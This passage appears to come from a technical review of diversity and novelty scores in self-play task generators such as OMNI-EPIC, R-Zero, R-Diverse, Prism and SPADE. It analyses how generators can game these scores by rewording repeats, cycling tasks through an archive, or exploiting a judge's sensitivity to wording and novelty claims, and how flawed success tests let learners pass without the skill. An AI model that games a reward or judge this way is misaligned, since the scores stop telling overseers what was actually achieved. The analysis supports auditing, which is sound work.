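- Retrieval finds the earlier task that the new one duplicates.
- The judge remains as reliable when the proposals change.

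Under OMNI-EPIC's prompt, GPT-4o can count a task as interesting if it is novel compared with earlier tasks, creative or surprising, fun to watch, suitably challenging, or useful. Only one of these conditions has to hold, so a judge that follows the prompt perfectly can approve an exact duplicate because it is useful. The rule is sensible for choosing worthwhile tasks, but approval was never intended as a test of novelty alone.

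There is some evidence that models can apply human standards of variety. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) replaced the hand-designed measures of quality-diversity search with a language model's judgments of opinion pieces, short stories and poems. The model's judgments agreed strongly with people's, and people also found the results better and more diverse. These texts could be judged just by reading them, but a model judging an environment also has to work out from code what will happen when a robot acts in it.

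### How wording affects the verdict

More recent work on research ideas gives reason for caution. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models as judges of novelty. They first compared machine-learning papers whose reviewers agreed that the idea was original with papers whose reviewers agreed that it wasn't. In a second test, they replaced the unoriginal papers with ideas from a language model that was given only the name of a research area.

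The best judge of single ideas did well on the second test, scoring 88.9 out of 100. But small changes to the prompt had large and unpredictable effects. Removing a warning against trivial or incremental contributions raised one judge's score by 12.7 points and lowered another's by 8.2. Judges also had to choose the more novel of two ideas. Telling them that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could reverse the verdict on more than half of the pairs. When the verdict on a pair reverses, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

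The format of an idea also affected some judges' scores. The researchers rewrote every idea as a short plan with two parts, purpose and mechanism, and kept the content the same. Two judges' scores fell by 6.3 and 8.2 points, while those of the other four changed by 3.5 points or less. A generator that happened to use a favourable format could therefore score higher with some judges without changing its tasks.

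Claims of novelty may also influence a judge. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 journal articles that British universities had submitted for a national assessment. In all four broad subject groups, ChatGPT gave abstracts with phrases such as "the first attempt" higher quality scores, by 0.08 to 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 4. In 30 of 34 fields, the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigour. Part of the difference may be deserved, because researchers who have done original work have more reason to call it original.

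Experiments that change only the text avoid that problem, and Kousha and Thelwall summarise several from 2026. In one, language models rewrote 120 conference papers to make their novelty claims more assertive or more cautious. Model reviewers generally scored the assertive versions higher and the cautious ones lower, although the effect varied between models. In another, a system repeatedly paraphrased the abstracts of 640 papers, using the reviewers' scores as feedback and trying to preserve the meaning. The scores rose even though the rest of each paper stayed the same. Something similar could happen in an environment generator, where approved descriptions go back into the prompt as examples.

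These experiments concern research papers, so their numbers don't carry over to OMNI-EPIC. An environment comes with code, so the judge can check a bold description against it. But OMNI-EPIC's judge also works from text, and its instructions contain no warning against trivial variations.

### Descriptions that don't match the simulation

The judge reads an environment's description and code but doesn't see it run. In one task Faldor and colleagues use to illustrate the variety of their long run, the robot cleans up a construction site. According to the description, it must pick up bricks, metal and planks one at a time and put them in the right bins, while a bulldozer pushes dirt around and an excavator swings its arm. In the code, the excavator is a sphere that moves in a circle. A piece of debris counts as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when it then touches the correct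 bin. The robot therefore has to push blocks to three targets while avoiding two moving obstacles. A judge that relied on the description would compare the archive with a task the code doesn't implement.

Two tasks from the detailed run with training show a less visible mismatch. In both, the robot is supposed to push a two-metre cube into a round target zone on a flat surface 50 metres wide. The descriptions are nearly the same, though in the second task the robot starts at a random position. If the second task was a revision of the first after a failed attempt, the judge may never have had to approve it as new. But the second task's success test measures the robot's distance from the zone, not the cube's, so the robot can succeed by driving there without the cube. This makes the second task easier, a difference that doesn't appear in either description.

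Errors like this are hard to catch by reading the code, because the measured quantity is labeled as the distance from the cube to the target zone. Running the environment with a simple test policy that drives straight to the zone would reveal the mistake at once.

### Duplicates that retrieval misses

GPT-4o can recognise a duplicate only if the original is among the ten tasks it receives. Ten tasks are at least half the archive in a run with about 20 tasks, but only 5% of an archive of 200, so the result depends much more on the embedding in the larger archive.

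Suppose an archive contains task A, in which a robot pushes a box onto a plate in a warehouse, and 30 unrelated tasks set in space. The generator then proposes task B, which is the same as A but set on a spaceship. If the embedding responds mainly to the setting, all ten retrieved tasks will be set in space, so A will not be among them. Even a perfect judge would then approve B by mistake, because B does differ from all ten.

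The coverage measure uses the same embedding, so it would then probably count B as new too. If the embedding places B far from A, the judge does not see A, and B gets its own cell. A rise in coverage is therefore weak evidence that retrieval works. Measuring coverage with a different embedding, or with the performance of a set of agents, would make the two errors less likely to coincide.

The embedding may be better than this example suggests, because it includes the code, much of which would stay the same if only names and colours changed. The robot also learned a median of 63.2% of the tasks when it started from the policy for the most similar solved task, compared with 36.8% when it started from scratch. This is consistent with tasks with similar embeddings requiring similar skills. But any trained policy might help a robot that would otherwise have to learn to move from scratch, and the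 researchers did not compare the nearest policy with a randomly chosen one.

Better retrieval may not be enough either. Sternlicht and colleagues gave their judges five abstracts of related work for each idea, but on the test with generated ideas, this significantly changed the score of only one judge in six.

### When more of the proposals are duplicates

Duplicates can make up a growing share of approved tasks even if the judge's error rates stay constant. Suppose the judge approves 20% of duplicates and 90% of new tasks, and 60 of every 100 proposals are duplicates. It approves 12 duplicates and 36 new tasks, so duplicates make up 25% of approved tasks. Later, the generator produces fewer new tasks, and 90 of every 100 proposals are duplicates. The judge then approves 18 duplicates and 9 new tasks, and the duplicates' share rises to 67%.

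These numbers are invented, but in general the quality of the accepted tasks depends on the mix of proposals as well as on the judge. Test results from a balanced sample of new and duplicate tasks, or from the early part of a run, may therefore not reflect what the system will accept later.

In this example, the drop in the approval rate from 48% to 27% at least gives a warning. That warning can disappear if the judge also becomes less reliable. Suppose the generator has learned to describe tasks in a style the judge tends to favour, so the judge now approves 40% of duplicates. Out of every 100 proposals, it then approves 36 duplicates and 9 new tasks. The approval rate is 45%, close to the original 48%, but 80% of the approved tasks are duplicates.

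Auditors could estimate the judge's error rates by regularly mixing known duplicates into the proposals. They would need to write these duplicates in the generator's current style, because duplicates from the start of the run would measure only how reliable the judge was then.

Zhang and colleagues expected Goodhart's law to apply to the judge as well, for example if someone trained a generator's weights on the judge's verdicts. They proposed collecting new human ratings of the judge's output and retraining the judge on them as often as necessary.

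## Generators trained against a diversity score

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use a judge's verdicts to select tasks but do not update the generator's weights. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained the generator itself with reinforcement learning, so an error in its score could affect everything it later produced. Their experiments provide the most direct evidence of gaming, but most of them involve systems that write questions rather than environments. R-Zero, R-Diverse and Prism generate maths problems, and another experiment used questions about what a short program will print. These questions have a text and an answer but no states or transitions. SPADE writes full environments, but its reward contains no diversity score, so it shows what happens to variety without a direct reward for it.

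### R-Zero's reward

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with two copies of one language model. One copy, the generator, writes maths problems, and the other, the learner, tries to solve them. They train in turns. Nobody supplies problems or answers, so the learner trains on the answer it gives most often to each problem.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, write the generator's reward for a question q as

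reward(q) = min(s, 1 − s) − λ × (questions in q's cluster ÷ questions in the batch)

Here, s is the share of the learner's attempts that end in its most common answer. If five out of ten attempts give that answer, s is 0.5 and the first term reaches its maximum of 0.5. If nine do, the term drops to 0.1. The term acts as a learnability filter, but it measures the consistency of the learner's answers rather than their correctness, because R-Zero has no answer key.

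The second term is the diversity score, applied as a penalty. R-Zero compares every pair of questions in a batch using BLEU, a formula from machine translation that counts the short word sequences two texts share. It then groups questions that overlap heavily into clusters. Each question's penalty is its cluster's share of the batch, multiplied by a weight λ.

Suppose λ is 1 and a batch of 100 questions contains 20 counting problems with nearly the same wording, all at the ideal difficulty. Each gets a reward of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the generator phrases the same 20 problems in four different ways, they may form four clusters of five, and each then gets 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. The reward rises by half, but the learner has nothing new to learn. Since R-Zero trains the generator on this reward, the kind of phrasing that raised it will become more common.

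The penalty covers only the current batch, so a generator can incur almost no penalty, even without rewording, by writing one question of each familiar type and submitting much the same set in every batch.

### A falling penalty and rising repetition

Li and colleagues found both kinds of repetition in R-Zero. They call repetition across rounds of training the *local diversity illusion*, because the penalty enforces variety only within a batch. In the *surface diversity illusion*, questions within a round differ in wording but need nearly the same reasoning.

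R-Zero's repetition penalty fell steadily during training, so by that measure its questions were becoming more varied. Over the same period, two other measures of repetition rose, one comparing new questions with those from earlier rounds and the other comparing questions within a round. Both used embeddings of programs that solve the questions, which made them less sensitive to phrasing. This is gaming in the sense that the score improved while the diversity it was meant to track declined.

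The researchers also used GPT-4o to compare each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share it labeled as repeats rose from 71% to 84%.

Those percentages depend heavily on the judge's instructions. GPT-4o had to count two problems as duplicates if they used the same core method, such as modular arithmetic, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. By that standard, most exercises in a textbook chapter would be duplicates. Some of the rise might also have happened with an unchanging generator, since the stock of earlier questions grows every round, giving each new question more chances to match. But a growing stock doesn't make a rise inevitable. Under the same judge, the share of duplicates for R-Diverse, the researchers' own system, fell from 59% to 53% while its stock also grew.

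The evidence is stronger for the local illusion (repetition across rounds) than for the surface illusion (repetition within a round). GPT-4o's judgments support the finding of repetition across rounds. Both reported measures of repetition within a round come from the same embeddings of solver programs, so a fault in those embeddings would affect both.

Li and colleagues give examples of the repeats. Three questions from different rounds ask how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. Another three ask for the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by three given numbers, and differ only in those numbers. A third group uses different stories about painting a row of houses so that neighbours differ in colour, but the number of ways to paint n houses with k colours is k(k − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ in each story.

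The researchers say the "MATHEMATICS" questions have relatively low BLEU scores, but two of them share a run of 14 words, and the standard formula puts their overlap at about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. R-Zero's penalty more likely missed them because they came from different rounds, so it never compared them. The divisibility questions aren't perfect duplicates either. A learner can see at once that the answer is 3 when the divisors are 3, 4 and 5, but has to work it out when they are 5, 7 and 11.

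*OCNR*, another paper on question generators, reports the same drift towards problems the learner has already mastered, even with methods that encourage surface variety. It argues that problems must be new to the learner as well as diverse, and it proposes a novelty reward on that basis.

### Memory and solver code

R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's two-player design and changes how it measures repetition. To deal with the local illusion, it stores the embedding of every earlier question of suitable difficulty and adds a second penalty:

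penalty = 0.5 × max(0, m − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, a − 0.25)

m is the new question's similarity to the closest stored question, and a is its average similarity to all of them. If m is 0.9 and a is 0.35, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, which cancels half of the largest possible difficulty reward. The average matters because a question can keep some distance from each earlier one and still sit in the middle of a crowded topic. R-Diverse also replays old questions to the learner, as 30% of its training data, so that it doesn't forget earlier skills while the generator moves on.

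R-Diverse deals with the surface illusion by comparing solutions. A coding model translates each question into a short Python function that solves it. The instructions forbid comments and meaningful variable names and require all numbers to be kept out of the function's body, so a puzzle about 35 heads and 94 legs among chickens and rabbits becomes two equations in x and y. A similar puzzle about vehicles and wheels should produce almost the same function. A second model embeds each function, and R-Diverse uses the distances between embeddings to compare questions within a batch and against the stored questions.

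After three rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero averaged 49.07 on seven maths benchmarks and R-Diverse 50.68, compared with 42.58 for the untrained model. Two rounds later, R-Zero had lost nearly all its gains, falling to 42.9, while R-Diverse rose to 52.59. With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Zero declined less, to 53.1, and R-Diverse reached 56.46. The new penalties didn't disrupt the generator's choice of difficulty. When graded against GPT-4o's answers, the current learner solved between 47% and 51% of each new set of questions.

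Removing parts of the smaller system gave these results:

| Version of R-Diverse | Average maths score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.59 |
| Without replay of old questions | 51.18 |
| Without translation into code | 50.79 |
| Without the whole code-based comparison | 50.50 |
| Without the penalty for resembling stored questions | 49.88 |
| Without any use of memory | 49.62 |

Memory appears to matter more than code, which would mean that repetition across rounds did more damage than disguised repetition within one. But the differences are small, and the table has only one score per version. On AIME 2025, one of the seven benchmarks, the full system's score jumped from 6.25 to 16.04 between its third and fourth rounds. That change alone moves the average by 1.4 points, nearly as much as removing the translation step did. The changes together probably prevented R-Zero's decline, but the evidence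 for ranking them is much weaker.

R-Diverse's diversity results also need some caution. R-Diverse trains its generator to reduce similarity between code embeddings, then uses the same embeddings to measure repetition and to find the three earlier questions that GPT-4o compares with a new one. A repeat whose solver code looks unusual could pass all of these checks. A generator might achieve this by adding a step, such as asking for the remainder when the answer is divided by 1,000. Even so, GPT-4o judged more than half of R-Diverse's questions to be repeats. The benchmark scores are better evidence than the diversity results because they aren't part of the generator's reward.

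Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on expressing a problem as code and may not work in areas that are hard to formalise. Applying it to environments is also difficult because R-Diverse compares solutions, whereas a generated environment's code defines the rules. Comparing solutions would correctly separate the hidden-lever warehouse from the original and its spaceship copy, but someone or something would have to write those solutions first. For a robot that works from camera images, there may be no short program to write.

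### Rewards for rare topics

In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) addresses R-Zero's problem by sorting questions into fixed clusters. He argues that a penalty on word overlap misses questions that repeat the same meaning in different words, and that it keeps no record of earlier rounds. His system, Prism, computes embeddings of about 12,500 competition problems and divides them into 128 clusters, many of which correspond to topics such as number theory or probability. Prism counts how often the generator's questions fall in each cluster and carries the counts over from round to round.

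If p is the share of the learner's attempts that agree with the majority answer, the reward is

reward(q) = max(0, 1 − |p − 0.75| / 0.4) × (1 + 5 × e^(−n/n̄))

n is the count for the question's cluster and n̄ the average count over all clusters. Questions with p below 0.5 or above 0.9 earn nothing. For a question at the ideal difficulty, p = 0.75, the reward is 6 in a cluster the generator has never visited, 2.84 in one with an average count and 1.25 in one with three times the average.

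With this multiplication, the generator earns nothing for rare but unsolvable questions, as Mishra intends. Within the permitted range, however, rarity can easily outweigh difficulty. A question at the upper limit of p = 0.9 earns 3.75 in an unvisited cluster, more than a question of ideal difficulty earns in an average cluster.

Prism's map blocks some of the tricks that work on R-Zero. Twenty rewordings that stay in one cluster add to the same count, even if the generator submits them in separate batches. The counts decay by 1% per batch, so a cluster that the generator leaves alone loses half its count in about 69 batches. Mishra wants old topics to become worthwhile again, but the same rule would reward a generator that cycles through the clusters with the same questions each time. The embedding also comes from the question's text, so Prism will reward a new story that moves a problem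 into another cluster. A text embedding may place the spaceship far from the warehouse, for example.

Mishra compared Prism with five other systems on seven maths benchmarks, and Prism scored highest on six. It beat R-Zero by 3.98 points on American Mathematics Competitions problems and by 3.68 on Minerva Math. Part of the gain may come from another change, because Prism starts each round's generator from the latest learner, while R-Zero continues from the previous generator.

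### Filtering what enters training

None of these rewards guarantees that a question has a definite answer. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that matters, using questions whose answers a computer can check. The generator writes a short Python program and an input, and the learner predicts what the program will print. A gate runs each program twice and normally lets it into training only if it prints the same thing both times.

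With the gate in place, all three combinations of rewards that the researchers tried worked well, raising accuracy from about 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71. Without the gate, all four combinations ended below 0.01. Changing the rewards made almost no difference to that outcome, although it did change how the system failed:

- Some learners earned their reward by agreeing with their own other attempts. Within about 200 steps they became almost unanimous and almost always wrong.
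- Other learners had to match the program's real output. The generator filled the training set with programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displays numbers, so there was nothing useful to learn.

To separate these failures, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny invented programming language in which every program prints one whole number. Without the gate, learners rewarded for matching the real output now stayed near their starting accuracy of 0.53, because no program in the language could be ambiguous. Learners rewarded for agreement still collapsed, to 0.38 and 0.18.

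That collapse happened faster when the generator had access to the correct outputs. The researchers attribute this to the generator writing cleaner programs, on which the learner's attempts could agree sooner. When they let the gate pass 5% of the programs that failed the test, the gap between the learner's agreement and its real accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44, long before its results on a mixed set of validation questions got worse.

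The gate checks whether a question is usable but doesn't measure novelty, so the same program would pass it repeatedly. No reward in the study included a diversity term, but the result matters for diversity scores because broken programs can differ from one another as much as working ones. A novelty reward without such a gate could easily favour them. A gate alone isn't enough for open-ended progress. Even in stable runs, Pu and colleagues found a ceiling on learning, which they attributed to the generator's limited ability to come up with new problems.

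### SPADE and the hint-based reward

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write whole environments as Python programs. In each program, one function starts an episode, and another takes the learner's action and returns the next observation and a reward. The same model acts as generator and learner, with different instructions for each role, and training in either role updates the same weights.

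For each environment the generator also writes a hint, a few sentences about the key insight that must not give away the answer. The learner plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The generator's basic reward is the difference:

regret = average return with the hint − average return without it

In one published example, the learner averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a regret of 0.35. Regret is zero if the learner always solves the environment or can't solve it even with the hint. Regret makes up 40% of the generator's reward. The other 60% depends on how often the learner wins without the hint, with the maximum given for a win rate between 40% and 60%.

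This reward doesn't compare an environment with earlier ones, so a second maze can earn as much as the first if it is equally hard. Variety has to come from the generator's prompt. Each prompt includes a document from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science texts from textbooks and web pages. It also includes high-regret examples from a memory of up to 200 past environments for the generator to build on.

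### The Vendi score

Liu and colleagues measured the variety of these environments with the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced. It estimates how many effectively different items a set contains. For n items, the calculation starts from a table K of the similarities between all pairs, with 1 for an item's similarity to itself. Dividing the table by n and taking its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ gives a set of numbers that add up to 1, and the score is

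Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If all the items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no item resembles any other, all the eigenvalues are 1/n and the score is n.

With two items of similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Suppose a generator has written the same task twice and the embedding gives the two texts a similarity of 0.9. The eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is 1.22. If the generator rewords one text so that the similarity falls to 0.5, the eigenvalues become 0.75 and 0.25 and the score rises to 1.75, even though the set still contains only one task. With 24 copies, the same drop in similarity between every pair would raise the score from about 1.9 to about 9.0.

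### One maze, 41 times

Liu and colleagues report Vendi/n, the Vendi score divided by the number of environments in the sample, here 100. For the full system it was 0.68, so the 100 environments counted as about 68 different ones. Without the outside documents it was 0.04, or about four different environments.

In smaller samples of 24, the score of the run without documents began at about 1.6, rose to 5.2 around step 100 as the generator explored, and then fell back to about 2. Between steps 290 and 312, the generator produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, changing only the layout and minor wording in the rules. Over the same steps, the full system's environments covered subjects such as probability, volcanoes, blood and radar.

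The 41 mazes are a case of visible collapse rather than gaming. The generator had no diversity score to raise, and the Vendi score correctly dropped when its output became repetitive. A generator that was gaming the score might disguise the mazes as a warehouse, a hospital and a radar station, and the score would stay high. SPADE's results are strong evidence that a generator can get stuck on one task without outside material, but they don't show that it disguised the repetition.

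Exact-match checks would have helped little in either case. Liu and colleagues report that all 3,310 environments from the full system were different programs, but changing only the layout of a maze also produces a different program.

### What the calibration covers

To give the Vendi score a scale, the researchers calculated it for batches of 24 environments with known contents. Identical environments scored 1.0, batches from a single subject scored between 14.8 and 16.5, and batches drawn from the whole run scored 21.3. The full system's batches scored 20.8 at the start of training and 21.0 at the end, so they were nearly as varied as batches drawn from the whole run.

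The calibration shows that the score detects exact copies and a narrow range of subjects. It didn't test a batch that repeats one task 24 times with different surface details. The single-subject figures suggest that the score might miss this kind of repetition. For instance, 24 physics environments could count as about 15 different ones even if the learner only had to take some readings and put them into a formula in each. If the same procedure were spread over different subjects, the batch could presumably score close to the ceiling of 21.3.

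One published batch of 24 environments suggests something like this. Sixteen kept a default name, and seven of the other eight have "Lab" in their names, including one for radar, one for quantum gates and one for trigonometric approximation. Names are weak evidence of what a learner has to do, but Liu and colleagues also describe a shift during training towards structured "laboratory" tasks, which the Vendi score didn't reflect.

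A second embedding, based on word frequencies, also showed a wide gap between the runs with documents (0.48 to 0.58) and the one without (0.05), so the collapse is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. This is a weaker check against disguise, because both embeddings use the environments' text and new vocabulary can change both. In the main embedding, a simple classifier could barely tell environments in the first half of the run from those in the second, although the code and opening observations had measurably changed.

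### Diversity and benchmark scores

A more direct way to judge the diversity score is to check whether it goes with better learning. Liu and colleagues tested each version of the system on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and reasoning. The table pairs the diversity of each run with the average score of its best checkpoint:

| Version | Vendi/n | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
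| Untrained model | – | 50.2 |
| Full system | 0.68 | 58.3 |
| Without memory | 0.69 | 53.2 |
| Without outside documents | 0.04 | 53.5 |
| Without memory or generator training | 0.70 | 40.5 |

The run with the highest diversity score (Vendi score) had by far the worst result, nearly ten points below the untrained model. The run that collapsed into mazes did slightly better than the one without memory, whose score was 17 times as high. The Vendi score on its own therefore poorly predicted how much the learner would gain. Difficulty probably explains this, since a learner gains little from varied environments if it always fails or always succeeds in them.

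The comparison is slightly biased against diversity, however, because Vendi/n covers a whole run while the benchmark score reflects only its best step. The run without documents reached its best score at step 111, when its variety was close to its peak, and did not improve after the variety disappeared. The full system also did much better than that run, although both had memory and a trained generator. Diversity seems to have helped when the difficulty was right.

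Another of their experiments limited the kinds of skill that the researchers tell the generator to aim for. They normally choose from six, such as spatial reasoning and logical deduction. With only two, the average benchmark score was 53.7 instead of 58.3. People defined those categories by what the learner has to do, so this result is better evidence for the value of structural variety than any distance between texts. It also suggests that assigning skills is a fairly easy safeguard, because a generator can't change its assigned skill by renaming things, though it can still write an environment that doesn't really exercise that skill.

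### Outside documents and diversity rewards

*SPICE*, which introduced an earlier system for generating questions from documents, explains why a generator might need outside material. A generator working alone has only its own weights to draw on, which limits the range of problems it can pose, however it samples. A diversity reward can push it towards the edges of that range, while a document can supply material for problems outside it.

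A generator also can't exploit documents the way it can exploit a diversity reward. The system picks the document, so the generator can't learn to choose convenient ones, but it can still learn to use a document superficially. In SPADE's games, a web page about a grandfather who had co-signed a car loan became an environment about a family dispute over the car. The document shaped that task, but a generator could instead take just the names and setting and attach them to a procedure it has used many times. The resulting surface variation would raise a text-based diversity score.

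SPADE relies less on the documents in its second application, environments in which the learner operates software tools. It prompts the generator to set the task in an assigned everyday area, such as banking or retail, instead of the document's academic subject. One banking environment started from a piece of database code. The diversity figures of 0.68 and 0.04 come from the games, so they don't measure how much the documents contribute to diversity in the tool-use environments.

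Hamish Ivison compared the two approaches in a May 2026 blog post, "Diversity as the bottleneck in self-play". According to Liu and colleagues, he found that a generator without outside material collapsed onto a handful of near-identical programs. Explicit diversity rewards didn't solve the problem, because the generator learned to exploit them once it trained on them. He found that conditioning on an outside corpus stayed effective longest. This is a direct report of the failure that R-Zero's falling penalty suggests. But Liu and colleagues summarise it in one sentence, with no figures and no account of which rewards failed or how the generator exploited them, so it is weaker evidence than R-Zero's measurements.

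EvoEnv, by Shi and colleagues, comes closer to an environment generator trained on a novelty score. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the generator writes reusable Python programs that pose problems and check the answers, and part of its reward is an embedding-based novelty bonus. The rest depends on passing validation and on difficulty, with a target of 30% correct answers. The programs are not full environments, because the learner answers once and nothing changes in response. With EvoEnv, one model's average on eight benchmarks rose from 72.4 to 74.8, so the training as a whole helped the learner. It isn't clear from that average whether the novelty bonus led to new kinds of problem or to familiar ones in new words. To find out, researchers would have to train the same generator without the bonus and compare what the two sets of problems require a learner to do.

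## Changes in the tasks that the scores miss

A diversity score can also fail by staying level while the tasks change, so someone who watches only the score won't notice the drift. This drift can be harmful, as when a faulty success test lets a learner pass without the skill, or welcome, as when environments stop revealing the solution method. It happens in four main ways: the code can depart from its description, the reward or success test can go wrong, the tasks can change in difficulty or validity, and the archive can change so that "new" means something different.

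### Code that departs from its description

Liu and colleagues published the full program of one early SPADE environment, about a family dispute over a car with a co-signed loan. The opening text mentions a debt larger than the car's value, an aunt who threatens to take the car, and a grandfather who may have made a will. The learner chooses among seven actions, such as checking the loan documents or consulting a lawyer. The program decides at random whether there is a will and what it contains, so the learner seems to need to investigate before acting.

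The learner can always win with the same two actions, asking the grandfather to transfer the title and then checking the title. The code grants the transfer whatever the will contains, and the check earns the full reward. If a later environment used nearly the same text but made the outcome depend on the will, the task would be different, but a score based on the text would hardly change.

A task's code can also differ from its description because the numbers in the description don't add up. In one OMNI-EPIC task from Faldor and colleagues, the robot has to cross water on five moving platforms. In the description, the platforms are 3 metres apart and the start and end are 20 metres apart, but five platforms at that spacing don't reach the end. The code leaves gaps of about 1 metre between the moving platforms and then a gap of 2.5 metres before the last one. This last gap is the hardest jump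 in the task, and the description doesn't mention it.

Some departures from the task description are harmless. In another task, the robot presses a button to lower a drawbridge. The code holds the bridge flat in the air and moves it instantly into place when the robot touches the button, rather than tilting it down. The robot still has to press the button and cross the bridge, as described.

An auditor usually has to run the environment to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. In the car example, trying every sequence of two menu actions takes only 49 short runs and would expose the shortcut.

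### Reward and success tests that go wrong

OMNI-EPIC's success test is separate from its reward function, and Faldor and colleagues argue that the test is less open to reward hacking because the robot doesn't train on it. They also compared the test's results with the judgments of 50 people, which matched 72.7% of the time.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the people judged an attempt successful. If they did so 73% of the time, a test that approved everything would have done equally well. The figure also doesn't separate false passes from false failures. After a false pass, the system treats the skill as learned and may use the policy as the starting point for a similar task. A false failure can steer the generator away from a whole type of task. For example, after the robot failed to push a box across moving platforms, later platform tasks left out pushing.

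A success test can be wrong even if nothing has exploited it. In the cube-pushing task, the success test measures the robot's distance from the target zone instead of the cube's, and the reward function has the same fault. The part of the reward meant for pushing the cube rewards the robot for approaching the zone, with a bonus for being inside it. A robot could learn from this to drive to the zone without the cube, and the test would count this as success. One model wrote both the reward and the test using the same distance function, so the test can't catch the error in the reward.

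Another task has two different faults. The robot has to start a chain reaction in a row of ten dominoes, but the success test only checks whether any domino is moving downwards, so knocking over the last one is enough. The reward function is supposed to give points for each domino that falls, but it depends on how many are falling at that moment. The robot gains 10 points when a domino starts to fall and loses them when it comes to rest. Unless the attempt ends in mid-fall, the gains and losses cancel out, apart from the effect of discounting.

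SPADE's tool-use environments have similar problems. The learner receives one instruction at a time, and the program moves on when a condition on the stored data is true. According to the generator's prompt, the biggest source of broken environments is conditions that can't be met or that are true before the learner acts. Liu and colleagues therefore added a program that rejects environments whose conditions cause errors at the start, and a language model that looks for conditions that are impossible or already satisfied.

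In one banking environment, the task is to pay an invoice from a checking account, but the success condition covers only whether the invoice is paid, so paying from any account passes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't catch this kind of omission.

A customer-support environment from near the end of training has a more serious fault. The learner must find all new high-priority tickets, but the condition for moving on is that exactly two such tickets exist. Searching doesn't change the number of tickets, so either the condition holds from the start and the learner can move on without searching, or searching can never satisfy it. The banking environment, from near the start of training, handles a similar instruction better by recording which account the learner looked up. Two published examples don't establish a trend, but the wording of the instructions doesn't show this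 difference.

### Shifts in difficulty and validity

A small change to a rule can make a task much easier. In one OMNI-EPIC run, the robot failed to cross a field of obstacles, and the system then generated an easier course with the same title. Faldor and colleagues describe the new course as having fewer obstacles, but the code only reduces the number from ten to nine. Other changes probably matter more. The obstacles now stand in a regular grid with gaps of at least 3.5 metres, whereas the first course placed them randomly and allowed gaps of just over 1 metre. Touching an obstacle ended the attempt on the first course, but according to the new description the robot now only loses points, so it can hit obstacles and still finish.

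SPADE shows how environments can change over a whole run while their diversity score stays level. Liu and colleagues measured several properties of the programs as well as the Vendi score:

| Measure | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score of a batch of 24 | 20.8 | 21.0 |
| Lines of code | 316 | 321 |
| Hidden state variables | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| Physics environments that print the governing formula | 25% | 5% |
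| Distinct reward levels per environment | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| Environments the learner wins 20% to 80% of the time | 16% | 31% |

The fall in printed formulas is welcome because a learner given the formula may only have to put numbers into it, without working out which relationship applies. Liu and colleagues attribute the change to the generator's training, since its instructions stayed the same throughout and the outside documents in its prompts showed no trend.

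The increase in the number of reward levels is harder to interpret. Most of the added levels give partial credit, which could help a learner that can't yet finish the task. But SPADE calculates the learner's return from only the reward at the final step, so a program can contain more reward levels without giving the learner a more detailed training signal.

The last row of the table reflects changes in both the learner and the tasks. The learner's overall win rate rose from 30% to 62% while the tasks were changing. Running a saved copy of the early learner in the late environments would show how much harder the tasks had become.

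The validity of tasks can also change. Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero's labels, which are the learner's own most common answers, became less accurate over successive rounds. When a label is wrong, the learner is rewarded for repeating the mistake and not for answering correctly. R-Zero's generator reward doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't check whether answers are correct. The reward is even highest when only half of the learner's attempts agree, which is when the most common answer is rather unreliable.

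R-Diverse, from Li and colleagues, keeps these self-made labels. It stores each question with the answer the learner favoured at the time, and later retrains the learner on some of these questions. If the system doesn't recalculate the stored answers, the learner can train on an early mistake long after it would have stopped making it.

Self-made labels don't always get worse. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labelled problems from an existing pool, and its labels became more accurate over three rounds even as it moved to harder problems. The system also had some problems with known answers, and no generator was inventing new problems. The different results suggest that the source of the problems matters, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate its effect.

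### When the archive changes

A novelty score compares a task with a reference set, so it can change even if the task doesn't. SPADE, for example, keeps a memory of up to 200 environments and drops the oldest first once it is full. Its main run produced 3,310. SPADE doesn't score novelty against this memory, but if a system used a similar one as its archive, a generator could cycle through 250 tasks in a fixed order. Each task would be dropped from the memory before it came up again, so every task would look new and the score would stay the same however many times the cycle repeated.

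An archive that keeps every question has the opposite effect. R-Diverse penalises a question partly for its similarity to the closest stored question. As the archive grows, a fixed question's similarity to its closest match can rise but never fall. A generator that keeps producing the same mix of questions will therefore tend to score worse over time, and a steady score may mean that its questions are becoming more varied.

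A novelty measure can also reach its maximum and stop being informative. In 97 of the 100 SPADE training steps that Liu and colleagues logged, every environment had an opening state that had never appeared before. Changing the layout is enough to create a new opening state, so this measure would have stayed near its maximum even if every environment had required the same skill.

Comparing each batch with a fixed set of tasks, as well as with the current archive, helps separate these effects. If novelty rises against the archive but not against the fixed set, the archive has probably changed more than the tasks have.

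### What an embedding can detect

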